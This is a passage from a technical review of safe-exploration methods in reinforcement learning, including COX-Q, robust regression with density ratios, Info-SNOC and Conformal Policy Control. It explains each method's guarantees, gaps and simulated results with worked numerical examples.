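SAC with an ordinary penalty on average cost earned slightly more reward, but its average costs were 15.5 and 19.7. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are smaller than the reported spread between runs, so they are weak evidence that optimism improves the final policy on these tasks. On CityLearn, a simulation of heating and power use in buildings, ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC (−1,299 against −1,418), and both met the cost limit.

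All these costs come from tests of the learned policy. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe policy at deployment.

### COX-Q: a cap on the exploration step

Li, Kooij and Spaan's algorithm, Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q), tries to control cost during exploration too. It adjusts the shift in OAC in three ways:

1. **Direction.** Where the predicted cost is within the limit, exploration follows the upper bound on reward. Where it is over the limit, COX-Q chooses a direction that its critics predict will neither lower reward nor raise cost.
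2. **Length.** If a full step would push the average predicted cost over the limit, COX-Q shortens the step until the prediction just meets it. If the prediction is already over the limit and the step would raise it further, the policy does not shift.
3. **Feedback.** COX-Q reduces the maximum step when recent costs exceed the limit and increases it when they stay below.

In the braking example, suppose the critic is accurate and the target policy has a mean of 5 m/s. The predicted distance is 10 m, which is 1 m below the limit, and it rises by 4 m for each extra metre per second, so the cap allows a shift of 0.25 m/s. The true distance at 5.25 m/s is 11.03 m, slightly over the limit because the curve steepens. The car still draws its speed at random around that mean, so about half of its runs would exceed the limit. The cap controls average cost but offers little protection where every run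 must be safe.

COX-Q is more conservative when it trains its critics. Off-policy learners tend to underestimate cost, for the same reason that planners exploit errors in a dynamics model. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) identifies this bias as a key cause of constraint violations during training. On some tasks, COX-Q counters this bias by discarding the lowest cost predictions from its five critics.

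In ten runs on each of four walking robots with speed limits, COX-Q learned faster than on-policy methods and kept costs during training near or below the cost limit, especially in the middle and late phases. The paper gives the cost limit as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix, so it is hard to tell how strict the test was. On five harder navigation tasks, COX-Q matched or exceeded the other off-policy methods' rewards, and its costs eventually fell below the limit. Its exploration rule made little difference on these tasks because reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps.

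The driving tests counted accidents in three simulated scenarios, where a car had to overtake on a highway or turn left at a junction without traffic lights. CAL, from *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is an off-policy method with conservative cost estimates. The comparison uses a version of ORAC that Li, Kooij and Spaan rebuilt with COX-Q's critics.

| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
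|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Collisions in 2,000 tests | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Collisions in 2,000 tests | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| | Collisions in 2,000 tests | 36 | 28 | 21 |

During training, COX-Q had roughly a third to half as many unsafe events (collisions and departures from the road) as ORAC, which is good evidence that constraining the exploration step helps. ORAC's low collision count in overtaking is misleading because it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 tests. CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in every scenario but about twice as many collisions in testing. COX-Q's extra unsafe events in training may therefore have led to a safer final policy, though each method had only one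 training run per scenario.

These figures support learning in a simulator, where only the final policy can hurt anyone, but not on a public road. In the overtaking scenario, COX-Q had about one accident per 76 seconds of simulated driving, averaged over training. That count excludes the first 5,120 steps, when its critics had learned least.

### Before the cost critic has learned anything

Early in training, almost nothing protects the learner. If the braking car's untrained critic predicted a stopping distance near zero that rose by only 0.1 m for each extra metre per second, COX-Q's cost cap would allow a shift of 110 m/s. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that their analysis assumes accurate cost estimates and that, without them, COX-Q does not effectively control costs early on. In their navigation experiments, the critics underestimated cost at first, and the learner broke the limit in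 both training and tests. ORAC has the same weakness, since a predicted cost near zero can reduce the weight on cost to zero.

The limit on the distance between policies still applies, but staying close to the target policy is safe only if that policy is safe. Li, Kooij and Spaan report that the target policy starts out in the unsafe region in the navigation tasks. COX-Q's feedback rule reacts only after costs have occurred. Density ratios do not help either, because reweighting the buffer cannot reveal dangers the learner has not yet encountered.

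A pessimistic critic reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure and uses it to restrict the policy. The theory bounds the probability of failure throughout training, but failures still occurred in experiments that set the permitted probability to zero. The paper attributes them mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

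Li, Kooij and Spaan suggest adding a learned dynamics model or reachability analysis, which works out the states from which a system can still avoid danger. But a learned model would start out untrained, like the critics, so it could protect the first episodes only with prior knowledge, which these methods are designed to work without.

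## Estimating the shift with density ratios

A Gaussian process can't certify anything without a kernel and a norm bound, and a critic doesn't protect the agent until it has made a few errors. Some researchers try to avoid both problems by measuring how far a planned trajectory lies from the training data and widening the model's error bars to match. Liu and colleagues, whose fast-landing drone appeared in the opening section, treat each proposed trajectory as test data from a shifted distribution. Their error bars have to hold only along that trajectory, whereas the confidence bounds behind optimistic exploration hold at every input.

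Ordinary physics equations describe most of the motion, and the model learns only the *residual*, the force that those equations leave out, such as the push of the air on a drone near the ground. Below, $x$ is the state, $y$ is the residual, $p_{\text{src}}$ is the density of states in the training data (the source), and $p_{\text{trg}}$ is the density of states along the proposed trajectory (the target).

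### A game between estimator and adversary

The method is called robust regression and comes from *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016). That paper objects to the usual remedy, reweighting the training data, because it extrapolates heavily and can err greatly in practice. Robust regression sets up a game instead. An estimator picks a predicted distribution $P(y\mid x)$, and an adversary picks the "true" distribution $Q(y\mid x)$ that makes the prediction look worst:

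$$\min_P\;\max_{Q\in\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{trg}},\,y\sim Q}\left[-\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$P_0$ is a base distribution, a cautious guess made before seeing any data, and the loss measures how much worse $P$ predicts than $P_0$ does. The set $\Gamma$ restricts the adversary to distributions for which certain statistics $\Phi(x,y)$, averaged over the *source* states, match their averages in the training set up to a slack $\lambda$. The usual statistics are $y^2$ and the products of $y$ with features of $x$, which a neural network can learn.

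Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, write out the solution. It has three steps:

1. The two players can move in either order without changing the result. Against a fixed $Q$, the best prediction is $Q$ itself, and the loss becomes minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P_0$.
2. The adversary therefore chooses the $Q$ closest to $P_0$ that still agrees with the data.
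3. A Lagrange multiplier $\theta$ puts a price on disagreeing with the data. Closeness to $P_0$ counts in proportion to $p_{\text{trg}}(x)$, but agreement with the data counts in proportion to $p_{\text{src}}(x)$. Dividing by $p_{\text{trg}}(x)$ leaves the density ratio $r(x)=p_{\text{src}}(x)/p_{\text{trg}}(x)$ in front of $\theta$:

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_0(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x)\,\theta^\top\Phi(x,y)}.$$

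If $P_0$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the prediction is Gaussian too. With $\theta_y$ for the multiplier on $y^2$ and $m(x)$ for the value that the fitted features suggest,

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{2r(x)\theta_y+1/\sigma_0^2},\qquad \mu(x)=\sigma^2(x)\left(2r(x)\theta_y\,m(x)+\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

The mean is a weighted average of the estimate from the data and the base guess. Suppose $\sigma_0^2=1$, $\theta_y=50$, the base guess is 0 and the estimate from the data is 2.

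| Density ratio $r$ | Variance | Weight on the data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 99% | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

This ratio is the inverse of the weights in the previous section, so it goes to zero where there are no data, and the prediction returns to the base distribution. This avoids wild extrapolation, but far from the data the error bar is only as accurate as the base distribution. If the true residual can reach 5 and $\sigma_0^2=1$, the density ratio cannot correct this underestimate of the variance.

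### From prediction error to a certified trajectory

Let $W$ be the largest value of $p_{\text{trg}}/p_{\text{src}}$, so that no state is more than $W$ times as common on the new trajectory as in the data. For $n$ independent training points, Liu and colleagues state that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mean prediction $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trg}}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]\le W\left[\frac{1}{2RB+1/\sigma_0^2}+\lambda+4M\,\mathfrak{R}+3M^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right].$$

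$R$ is a lower limit on the estimated ratio $r$, $B$ is a lower limit on $\theta_y$, and $M$ is the largest difference between any two functions that the model can represent. $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well these functions can fit noise. The bracketed terms bound the error on the training distribution, and $W$ extends that bound to the new trajectory.

With $M=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 data points, the last term is 0.13. If $W=10$, the bound is therefore at least 1.3, which is uninformative because the squared error between two functions that differ by at most 1 cannot exceed 1. The learner would need about 17 million points to reduce that term's contribution to 0.01.

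The bound also applies to the average error along the trajectory, whereas a safety certificate requires a bound on the largest error. Liu and colleagues therefore give a companion result for trajectories that stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training states. If the true value and the prediction change by at most $L$ and $\hat L$ per unit of distance, moving away from the data adds at most $(L+\hat L)\epsilon$ to the error. This result doesn't involve $W$, but someone has to supply $L$, as in the braking car example.

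The next step turns prediction error into tracking error. A feedback controller subtracts the predicted residual and pulls the machine back towards its planned path. If the prediction is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_m$, the distance from the plan converges to at most $\gamma\epsilon_m$. For a system with one coordinate,

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\Lambda^2}+4},$$

where $K$ is the feedback gain and $\Lambda$ sets how heavily position errors count against velocity errors. With $K=5$ and $\Lambda=1$, $\gamma$ is about 0.45. Take a pendulum that must stay within 1.5 radians. If $\epsilon_m=2$, it may stray 0.89 from its plan, so only plans that swing to 0.6 radians or less are certain to be safe. If $\epsilon_m=1$, a plan that swings to 1 radian passes.

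The exploration algorithm works through a fixed pool of candidate trajectories. For each one it finds the largest predicted standard deviation $\sigma_{\max}$, sets $\epsilon_m=\beta\sigma_{\max}$, and draws a tube of radius $\gamma\epsilon_m$ around the plan. It discards every trajectory whose tube leaves the safe set, runs the remaining one with the lowest cost, adds the new data and refits the model. This procedure doesn't limit $W$ explicitly, but a trajectory far from past data has a small $r$, which widens its error bars and its tube. The learner therefore usually rejects such a trajectory until it has flown something closer to it. The certified set grows outwards from the data, much as it did for the braking car under pessimism. Since the training set starts empty, the base distribution alone certifies the first run and so takes the place of a safe policy prior.

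### The pendulum and the drone

Liu and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a pendulum in unknown wind had to follow $\sin t$ without passing 1.5 radians, and the pool contained the same trajectory at smaller amplitudes. In the other, a drone had to land quickly from a height of 1.5 without hitting the ground at a speed above 1, and a neural network trained on real flight data supplied the true ground effect. In both tasks, the learner began with gentle trajectories, moved on to more aggressive ones and stayed safe throughout. On the pendulum, the tracking error fell with each round.

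Liu and colleagues also ran the algorithm with Gaussian processes in place of robust regression, using two common kernels. Robust regression achieved shorter landing times than every Gaussian process, which they attribute to the kernels being a poor fit for the ground effect. This is a fair point in favour of robust regression, which can use neural network features when no good kernel is known. But the comparison covers only landing time on one simulated task, and they report that the kernels were hard to tune, so a better-tuned Gaussian process might have done better.

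### Info-SNOC: a reward for uncertainty

The algorithm explores only because faster trajectories happen to be the cheaper ones. When an informative trajectory is expensive, the learner can get stuck, like the car that never tried speed 4 because of the vibration. Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, add an explicit reward for uncertainty. Their planner, Info-SNOC (Information-cost Stochastic Nonlinear Optimal Control), minimises

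$$(1-\rho)\,\|u\|-\rho\sum_i\sigma_i(x,u),$$

where $u$ is the control effort and $\sigma_i$ are the standard deviations that robust regression predicts. With $\rho=0$ the planner only saves fuel, and with $\rho=1$ it only seeks uncertain states.

Safety enters as a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle. For a flat obstacle boundary $a^\top x+b\le 0$ and a permitted risk $\epsilon$, the planner requires

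$$a^\top\mu_x+b+\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}\,\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_x a}\;\le\;0,$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the mean and covariance of the predicted state. At $\epsilon=0.05$ the planned path must keep 4.4 standard deviations away from the boundary. If the state were known to be Gaussian, 1.6 would do. The wider margin is valid for any distribution with that mean and covariance, so it protects against a wrong shape but not against a wrong covariance.

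Nakka and colleagues simulated a spacecraft robot with eight thrusters and unknown friction, starting from 40 data points collected in a small safe area. They planned paths past obstacles with a permitted risk of 5% and executed each plan 1,000 times per round of learning, using a feedback controller but no other protection.

| Plan | Runs without collision, first round | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
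| Seeks uncertainty ($\rho=1$) | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| Saves fuel ($\rho=0$) | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 30.1% | 43.7% |

Planning with error bars clearly works better than planning without them. But the exploratory plans, which seek uncertainty, still collided in 10.7% of runs after 15 rounds, about twice the permitted risk. Nakka and colleagues attribute this to remaining errors in the learned model and to large predicted variances, which can push the thrusters to their limits. For real exploration, they add a safety filter that overrides the controller near obstacles. With the filter, the robot avoided the obstacles in all 20 trial runs, though that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 14%. So most of the protection during exploration seems to come from the filter rather than from the chance constraint.

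### Gaps between the proof and the algorithm

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses $\beta\sigma_{\max}$ instead of the bound with $W$, which they call hard to compute. The justification assumes that the true residual is a draw from the predicted Gaussian. The prediction is Gaussian because of the statistics and base distribution chosen for the game, and the derivation doesn't show that real wind follows it. The values of $\beta$ are also small, at 0.5 for the pendulum and 1 for the drone. A Gaussian variable stays within half a standard deviation of its mean only 38% of the time and within one standard deviation 68% of the time. Using the largest standard deviation on the whole trajectory adds some margin, though how much depends on the trajectory.

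The proof needs a repair because one step uses $|y^2-\hat f^2|$ as an upper bound on $(y-\hat f)^2$, which fails when the prediction has the wrong sign. For $y=1$ and $\hat f=-1$, the squared error is 4 but the supposed bound is 0. Such sign errors are plausible when predicting, for example, the wind resistance on a swinging pendulum, which changes sign twice per swing.

A more basic difficulty is the assumption of independent data. Feedback covariate shift violates it, and even without that shift, neighbouring states on one trajectory depend on each other. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) removes part of the problem with an error bound that holds simultaneously at every sample size, so a learner may look at its results before deciding when to stop. The bound still requires the source data to be independent draws from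 one distribution. The self-normalised bounds for Gaussian processes do not require this, which is probably the strongest argument for using them here.

Enabe and Provasi also separate two kinds of error. One comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as data arrive. The other is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}\big[(w^*(x)-\hat w(x))\,\ell(x)\big],$$

where $w^*$ is the true ratio of target to source density, $\hat w$ the estimated one and $\ell$ the model's loss. More data of the same kind do not remove this error unless the estimated ratio itself improves.

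### Why the ratio is hard to estimate

Liu and colleagues estimate the densities with *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The width of the bumps matters a great deal because the pendulum's planned swings are circles of different radius in the plane of angle and velocity, so two plans have no state in common. If the pendulum followed its plans exactly, the ratio on a new circle would be zero without the smoothing.

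In the braking car example, the predicted uncertainty depends strongly on the width of the Gaussian bumps. The data are at speeds of 1 and 2 m/s, and the proposed speed is 3 m/s. With $\theta_y=50$ and $\sigma_0=1$ as before, a width of 1 m/s gives $r=0.37$ and a predicted standard deviation of 0.16. The standard deviation rises to 0.36 at a width of 0.5 m/s and to 0.99, almost the full prior uncertainty, at 0.25 m/s. The bump width therefore plays much the same role as the kernel of a Gaussian process and also has to be chosen, which weakens the claim that robust regression avoids the tuning problem.

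Another oddity is that the ratio depends on each speed's share of the runs, regardless of how many runs there are. If the car has made ten runs at speed 5 and then makes 90 more at speed 2, the share of speed 5 falls from 1 to 0.1. For a plan that always drives at 5, the predicted variance would rise from 0.0099 to 0.09 unless refitting $\theta_y$ offset the increase, even though the car has lost no information. By contrast, a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel never has wider error bars after data are added.

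Everything above is in one or two dimensions. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) notes that modelling the two densities separately becomes intractable in high dimensions, and most newer methods estimate the ratio directly. These methods have trouble with the *density chasm*, which occurs when two distributions lie so far apart that hardly any samples fall between them. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) cites results showing that the number of samples needed for a reliable bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows exponentially with the divergence. For two Gaussians that differ by one standard deviation in every coordinate, the divergence is half the number of coordinates. With 12 coordinates, a common choice for a drone, the exponential of the divergence is about 400. With 58 coordinates, as in the robot arm on which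 Sukhija and colleagues tested OPAX, it is about $4\times10^{12}$.

Progress on this problem has been quick. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) tested estimators on distant high-dimensional distributions. When the true divergence was 20, an older method had a mean squared error of 284, or a typical error of about 17. The new method had a mean squared error of 0.72 when the true divergence was 40. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) also reports reliable estimates for distributions that are far apart. But these tests measure the accuracy of one number per pair of distributions, while a certificate requires the ratio at each state of a trajectory.

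The estimator also faces covariate shift at those states. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) points out that simple neural networks extrapolate linearly where data are scarce, which makes their ratio estimates wrong there. The paper instead divides $p$ by the average of $p$ and $q$, which caps the ratio at 2. This makes the estimates more stable, but it turns true ratios of 100 and 10,000 into 1.98 and 1.9998, which a safety margin based on $W$ would need to distinguish.

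### Does an estimated ratio still help?

Guo and colleagues provide the most direct test, though not on a control problem. They used robust regression to predict how well a new policy would do in one-step decisions, from data that another policy had collected. Their error bound covers inputs with no source data at all:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trg}}[\text{squared error}]\;\le\; mC\,[\,\cdots]+(1-m)H.$$

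Here $m$ is the share of target inputs that the data cover, $C$ is the largest density ratio among those inputs, the bracketed term is a training error like the one above, and $H$ is the error of the base guess. If the data cover 90% of the target inputs, $C=2$, the bracketed term is 0.01 and $H=1$, then the bound is 0.118. The 10% of target inputs that the data don't cover contribute 0.1 of this total.

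The comparison covered five families of estimators in 1,260 conditions built from nine public datasets. In these conditions, both the situations and the policy's choices had shifted. The table gives the number of conditions in which each family did best.

| Method | Ratios known | Ratios estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regression, full ratio | 607 | 161 |
| Robust regression, ratio for actions only | 372 | 690 |
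| Robust regression, ratio fixed at 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Ordinary regression | 148 | 265 |
| Reweighting alone | 40 | 60 |

Correcting for the whole shift worked best when the density ratios were known. When the ratios had to be estimated from data, the full correction did worse than ordinary regression, and a version that ignores half of the shift did best. I think this is good evidence that the theory is sound and that its weak point is the estimated ratio.

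Several papers try to rely less on the ratio. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) combines it with a separate model of the outcome, so that the final estimate converges to the truth if either the estimated ratio or the outcome model does. *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift* (2020) learns the ratio together with the predictor, but says the learned ratio may not match the true one. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) drops the ratio and keeps a controller in regions where the density of the training data stays above a threshold, but says a model can be inaccurate even there.

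Corrections of this kind are rare for dynamics models. A survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found only five methods that correct for a shift in distribution. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2022) gives a possible reason to correct for it. On simulated robots, the states and actions of past policies overlapped little with those of the current one. A model that predicted well on all the stored data could still be poor for the current policy, and training it to convergence hardly helped.

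Wang and colleagues nevertheless decided against estimating the shift in visited states and actions, because they considered it too hard with limited samples. Instead, they weight each past policy's data by how similarly that policy acts to the current one. If two old policies differ from the current one by 0.1 and 0.4, their data get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, before the current policy's own data are given a share. The learner can make this comparison because it stores its old policies and can compute their action probabilities in any state. The weighting made leading model-based methods learn faster on the simulated robots, in tasks without a safety limit.

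## Limiting the change of policy with conformal calibration

Ratios between state distributions are hard to estimate, but a learner can compute the ratio between two of its own policies exactly, because it can compute the probability of any action under each one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) build a safety method on this fact in *Conformal Policy Control*. The method needs only a policy with an acceptable risk and a record of what happened when that policy ran. It uses the record to calculate how far a new policy may depart from the old one, without assuming that any class of models can predict how the world will respond to the new policy, which is unknown in advance. The method is based on *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's past errors to compute error bars.

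### Error bars from held-out errors

Conformal prediction works with any model, good or bad. It takes the model's absolute errors on $n$ measurements not used in training, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the half-width of the error bar. The error bar then misses the true value with probability at most $\alpha$. With 99 measurements and $\alpha=0.1$, the half-width is the 90th smallest error.

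*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) briefly explains why this works. Suppose the measurements are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. Then the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among itself and the 99 held-out errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires no kernel or norm bound, and a poor model only makes the error bars wider. But the guarantee is an average over datasets and inputs, which is much weaker than the joint calibration at every input that the Gaussian process theorem provides.

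Letting the learner choose its own data breaks exchangeability. In the braking example, the straight line has no held-out error at speeds 1 and 2, so the error bar has zero width, although the line is wrong by 4.8 m at speed 5. That error was bound to be the largest because the learner used the earlier runs to pick a speed unlike the others.

### Reweighting for inputs the learner chose

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term feedback covariate shift for this situation. It considers a single round, in which the training inputs are drawn independently from one distribution and the training data then determine the distribution of the next input.

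Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting each held-out error in proportion to the density ratio at its input can restore the guarantee under ordinary covariate shift, where the new distribution does not depend on the data. Suppose the car's stopping distances are noisy, and its old policy drove at speed 2 with probability 0.9 and at speed 5 with probability 0.1. Of 99 held-out runs, 9 were at speed 5. If the new policy always drives at 5, the runs at speed 2 get a weight of zero, and each run at speed 5 gets a weight of 10. The coming run also gets a weight of 10, and its unknown error counts as infinite. With these ten equal weights, a 90% error bar uses the largest of the nine errors at speed 5, but a 95% error bar is infinitely wide because nine runs are too few for that level of confidence.

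Under feedback covariate shift, the new distribution would itself have been different with different data. The weight of training point $i$ therefore becomes

$$w_i \;\propto\; \frac{\tilde p\big(x_i;\; D_{-i}\cup\{(x_{\text{new}},y)\}\big)}{p(x_i)},$$

where $p$ is the training density and $\tilde p(\cdot\,;D)$ is the density from which the learner would pick its next input after training on $D$. The formula imagines that point $i$ and the new point had swapped places. It asks how likely the learner would have been to pick $x_i$ if it had trained on all the other points, including the new one with a candidate outcome $y$. The confidence set contains every $y$ that passes the weighted test, and Fannjiang and colleagues prove that it has the promised coverage for any model and any amount of data. The new distribution must not produce inputs that were impossible in the old one.

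The swapping takes a lot of computation because each combination of swap and candidate outcome requires training a new model. With 96 training points and the 111 candidate outcomes the researchers used, that makes 10,767 models. For ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and Gaussian processes, 97 are enough, because the prediction is a linear function of $y$. A learner with plenty of data can instead split it, train on one part and calibrate on the other, which reduces the problem to ordinary covariate shift.

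Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on protein design, where a learner proposes new proteins that its model predicts will be bright. Other researchers had measured all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, so every prediction could be checked. With a target of 90%, coverage over 2,000 trials never exceeded 92.4% on the blue-fluorescence data, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. They still grew as the learner pursued brighter proteins more aggressively, and in the most aggressive settings with little data, many of them spanned the entire range of measured values. In a second test, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17% of the proposed proteins got an infinite confidence set at the most aggressive setting, which is valid but gives the learner no information to plan with.

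### From one round to many

A reinforcement learner goes through many such rounds, and each input may depend on everything that happened before. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, call this multistep feedback covariate shift. They prove that conformal prediction remains valid for any joint distribution of the data with a density, provided that one weights each point by the probability that it came last, given the unordered collection of all points:

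$$\tilde w_i=\frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(n+t)=i}\;\prod_{j} p\big(x_{\sigma(j)}\mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(j-1)}\big)}{\sum_{\sigma}\;\prod_{j} p\big(x_{\sigma(j)}\mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(j-1)}\big)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is an input $x_i$ with its outcome, $n$ is the number of initial points, $t$ is the round, and $\sigma$ runs over all possible orders.

Suppose the car makes two runs, one at speed 2 and one at speed 5. The learner starts at 2 with probability 0.8 and at 5 with probability 0.2. After seeing the result at 2, it would choose 5 with probability 0.9, and after seeing the result at 5, it would choose 2 with probability 0.3. The order 2, 5 then has probability 0.72 and the order 5, 2 has probability 0.06. Given that the two runs were at these speeds, the run at speed 5 came last with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06) ≈ 0.92. If the runs were exchangeable, this probability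 would be 0.5.

The law that links speed to stopping distance contributes the same factor to every ordering, so it cancels out of this calculation. Only the learner's own choice probabilities remain, which the learner knows.

Computing the weights exactly soon becomes impossible because the number of orders grows factorially. Even after simplifications, 32 initial points and five rounds require about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last few rounds, which reduces this to 1,332 terms for two rounds. Their theorem does not cover this shortened version, but the method did well in simulations. On protein design, its coverage stayed above the target in all five rounds with ridge regression and all ten with a neural network, while the coverage of the standard and one-round methods fell below the target. Some of the neural network's intervals were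 again infinitely wide. In active learning, where the learner picks the inputs it is most uncertain about, the method maintained its coverage through 70 rounds.

### Correcting the error bars after each miss

One of the methods that lost coverage in the active learning tests was *adaptive conformal inference*, from the paper by Gibbs and Candès. It needs no weights and makes no assumptions about the data. After every prediction it adjusts the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to build the next error bar:

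$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next error bar wider and a hit makes it slightly narrower. With a target of 10%, nine hits cancel one miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses over $T$ predictions differs from the target by at most $(\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$. With their usual settings this is $181/T$. After 1,000 predictions, the miss rate could still be as high as 28% when the target is 10%, and guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point takes 18,100 predictions. In tests on stock prices, the method's coverage over two-year windows stayed near the target, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed error bars failed.

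For safe exploration, this guarantee has the same weakness as the signed sums of violations in primal-dual learning, because accurate predictions at familiar speeds can offset misses at dangerous ones. The error bar also widens only after a miss, which may be too late.

### Capping the new policy

A learner with valid error bars still needs a way to choose which policy to run. If it estimates the risk of many candidates from the safe policy's data and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe, it tends to pick a candidate whose risk it has underestimated by chance. An optimiser similarly tends to pick policies whose value is overestimated under its model. Conformal Policy Control (CPC) addresses this by including the selection in the calibration.

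In CPC, the agent sees a context $x$, takes an action $a$ and incurs a loss $\ell$ between 0 and $B$, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The user sets a tolerance $\alpha$ for the expected loss. Given a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised but untested policy $\pi_t$, Prinster and colleagues define the capped policy

$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

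The method caps each action's probability at $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are three actions, with violation rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.5. The safe policy takes them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which gives a risk of 0.0375. The optimised policy favours the third action, which earns the most reward, and uses probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, for a risk of 0.315. With $\beta=2$, the capped values are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, and rescaling doubles them to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20.

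| Cap $\beta$ | Action probabilities | Third action, relative to safe policy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 1 | 0.0375 |
| 0.5 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 2 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 12 | 0.315 |

A small cap recovers the safe policy, and a large cap recovers the optimised policy. Rescaling can raise the final ratio above $\beta$, as with the third action, which becomes four times as likely under a cap of 2. The guarantee still holds because the calibration uses the rescaled policy, but $\beta$ is not the actual limit on the change.

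The learner does not know the violation rates, so it has to choose $\beta$ from the record. A cap passes if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\alpha,$$

where $w_i$ is the ratio of the capped policy's probability to the recording policy's for the action in run $i$, and $w_{\max}$ is the largest ratio that could occur. The test adds one imaginary run with the greatest possible weight and the worst possible loss, to stand in for the run that is about to happen.

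With known violation rates and a tolerance of 0.10, the learner could set the cap at 1.25. If it instead has 400 recorded runs in which actions and violations occurred at their expected rates, with 5 violations from the second action and 10 from the third, the largest cap that passes is 1.03. With 80 runs at the same rates, it is 0.53. Less data therefore leads to a more cautious policy, without anyone having to tune a penalty.

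The search starts at the smallest cap and stops before the first one that fails, even if a larger one would pass. This prevents the learner from jumping to an aggressive policy that passes by luck. The estimated risk may rise, fall and rise again as the cap loosens, because a new policy can avoid some of the old policy's mistakes and make others. Earlier work on conformal risk control ruled this out by assuming that the loss moves in only one direction as the setting changes.

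### What the theorem promises

The guarantee holds for any number of recorded runs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon.$$

The term $\epsilon$ is the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one recorded run is replaced by another. With $\alpha=0.10$, $B=1$ and an average change of 5%, the bound is 0.145. The bound equals the tolerance only if no single run affects the cap. In the example, one more violation of the third action among the 400 runs would lower the cap from 1.03 to 0.82, though most replacements would change it far less.

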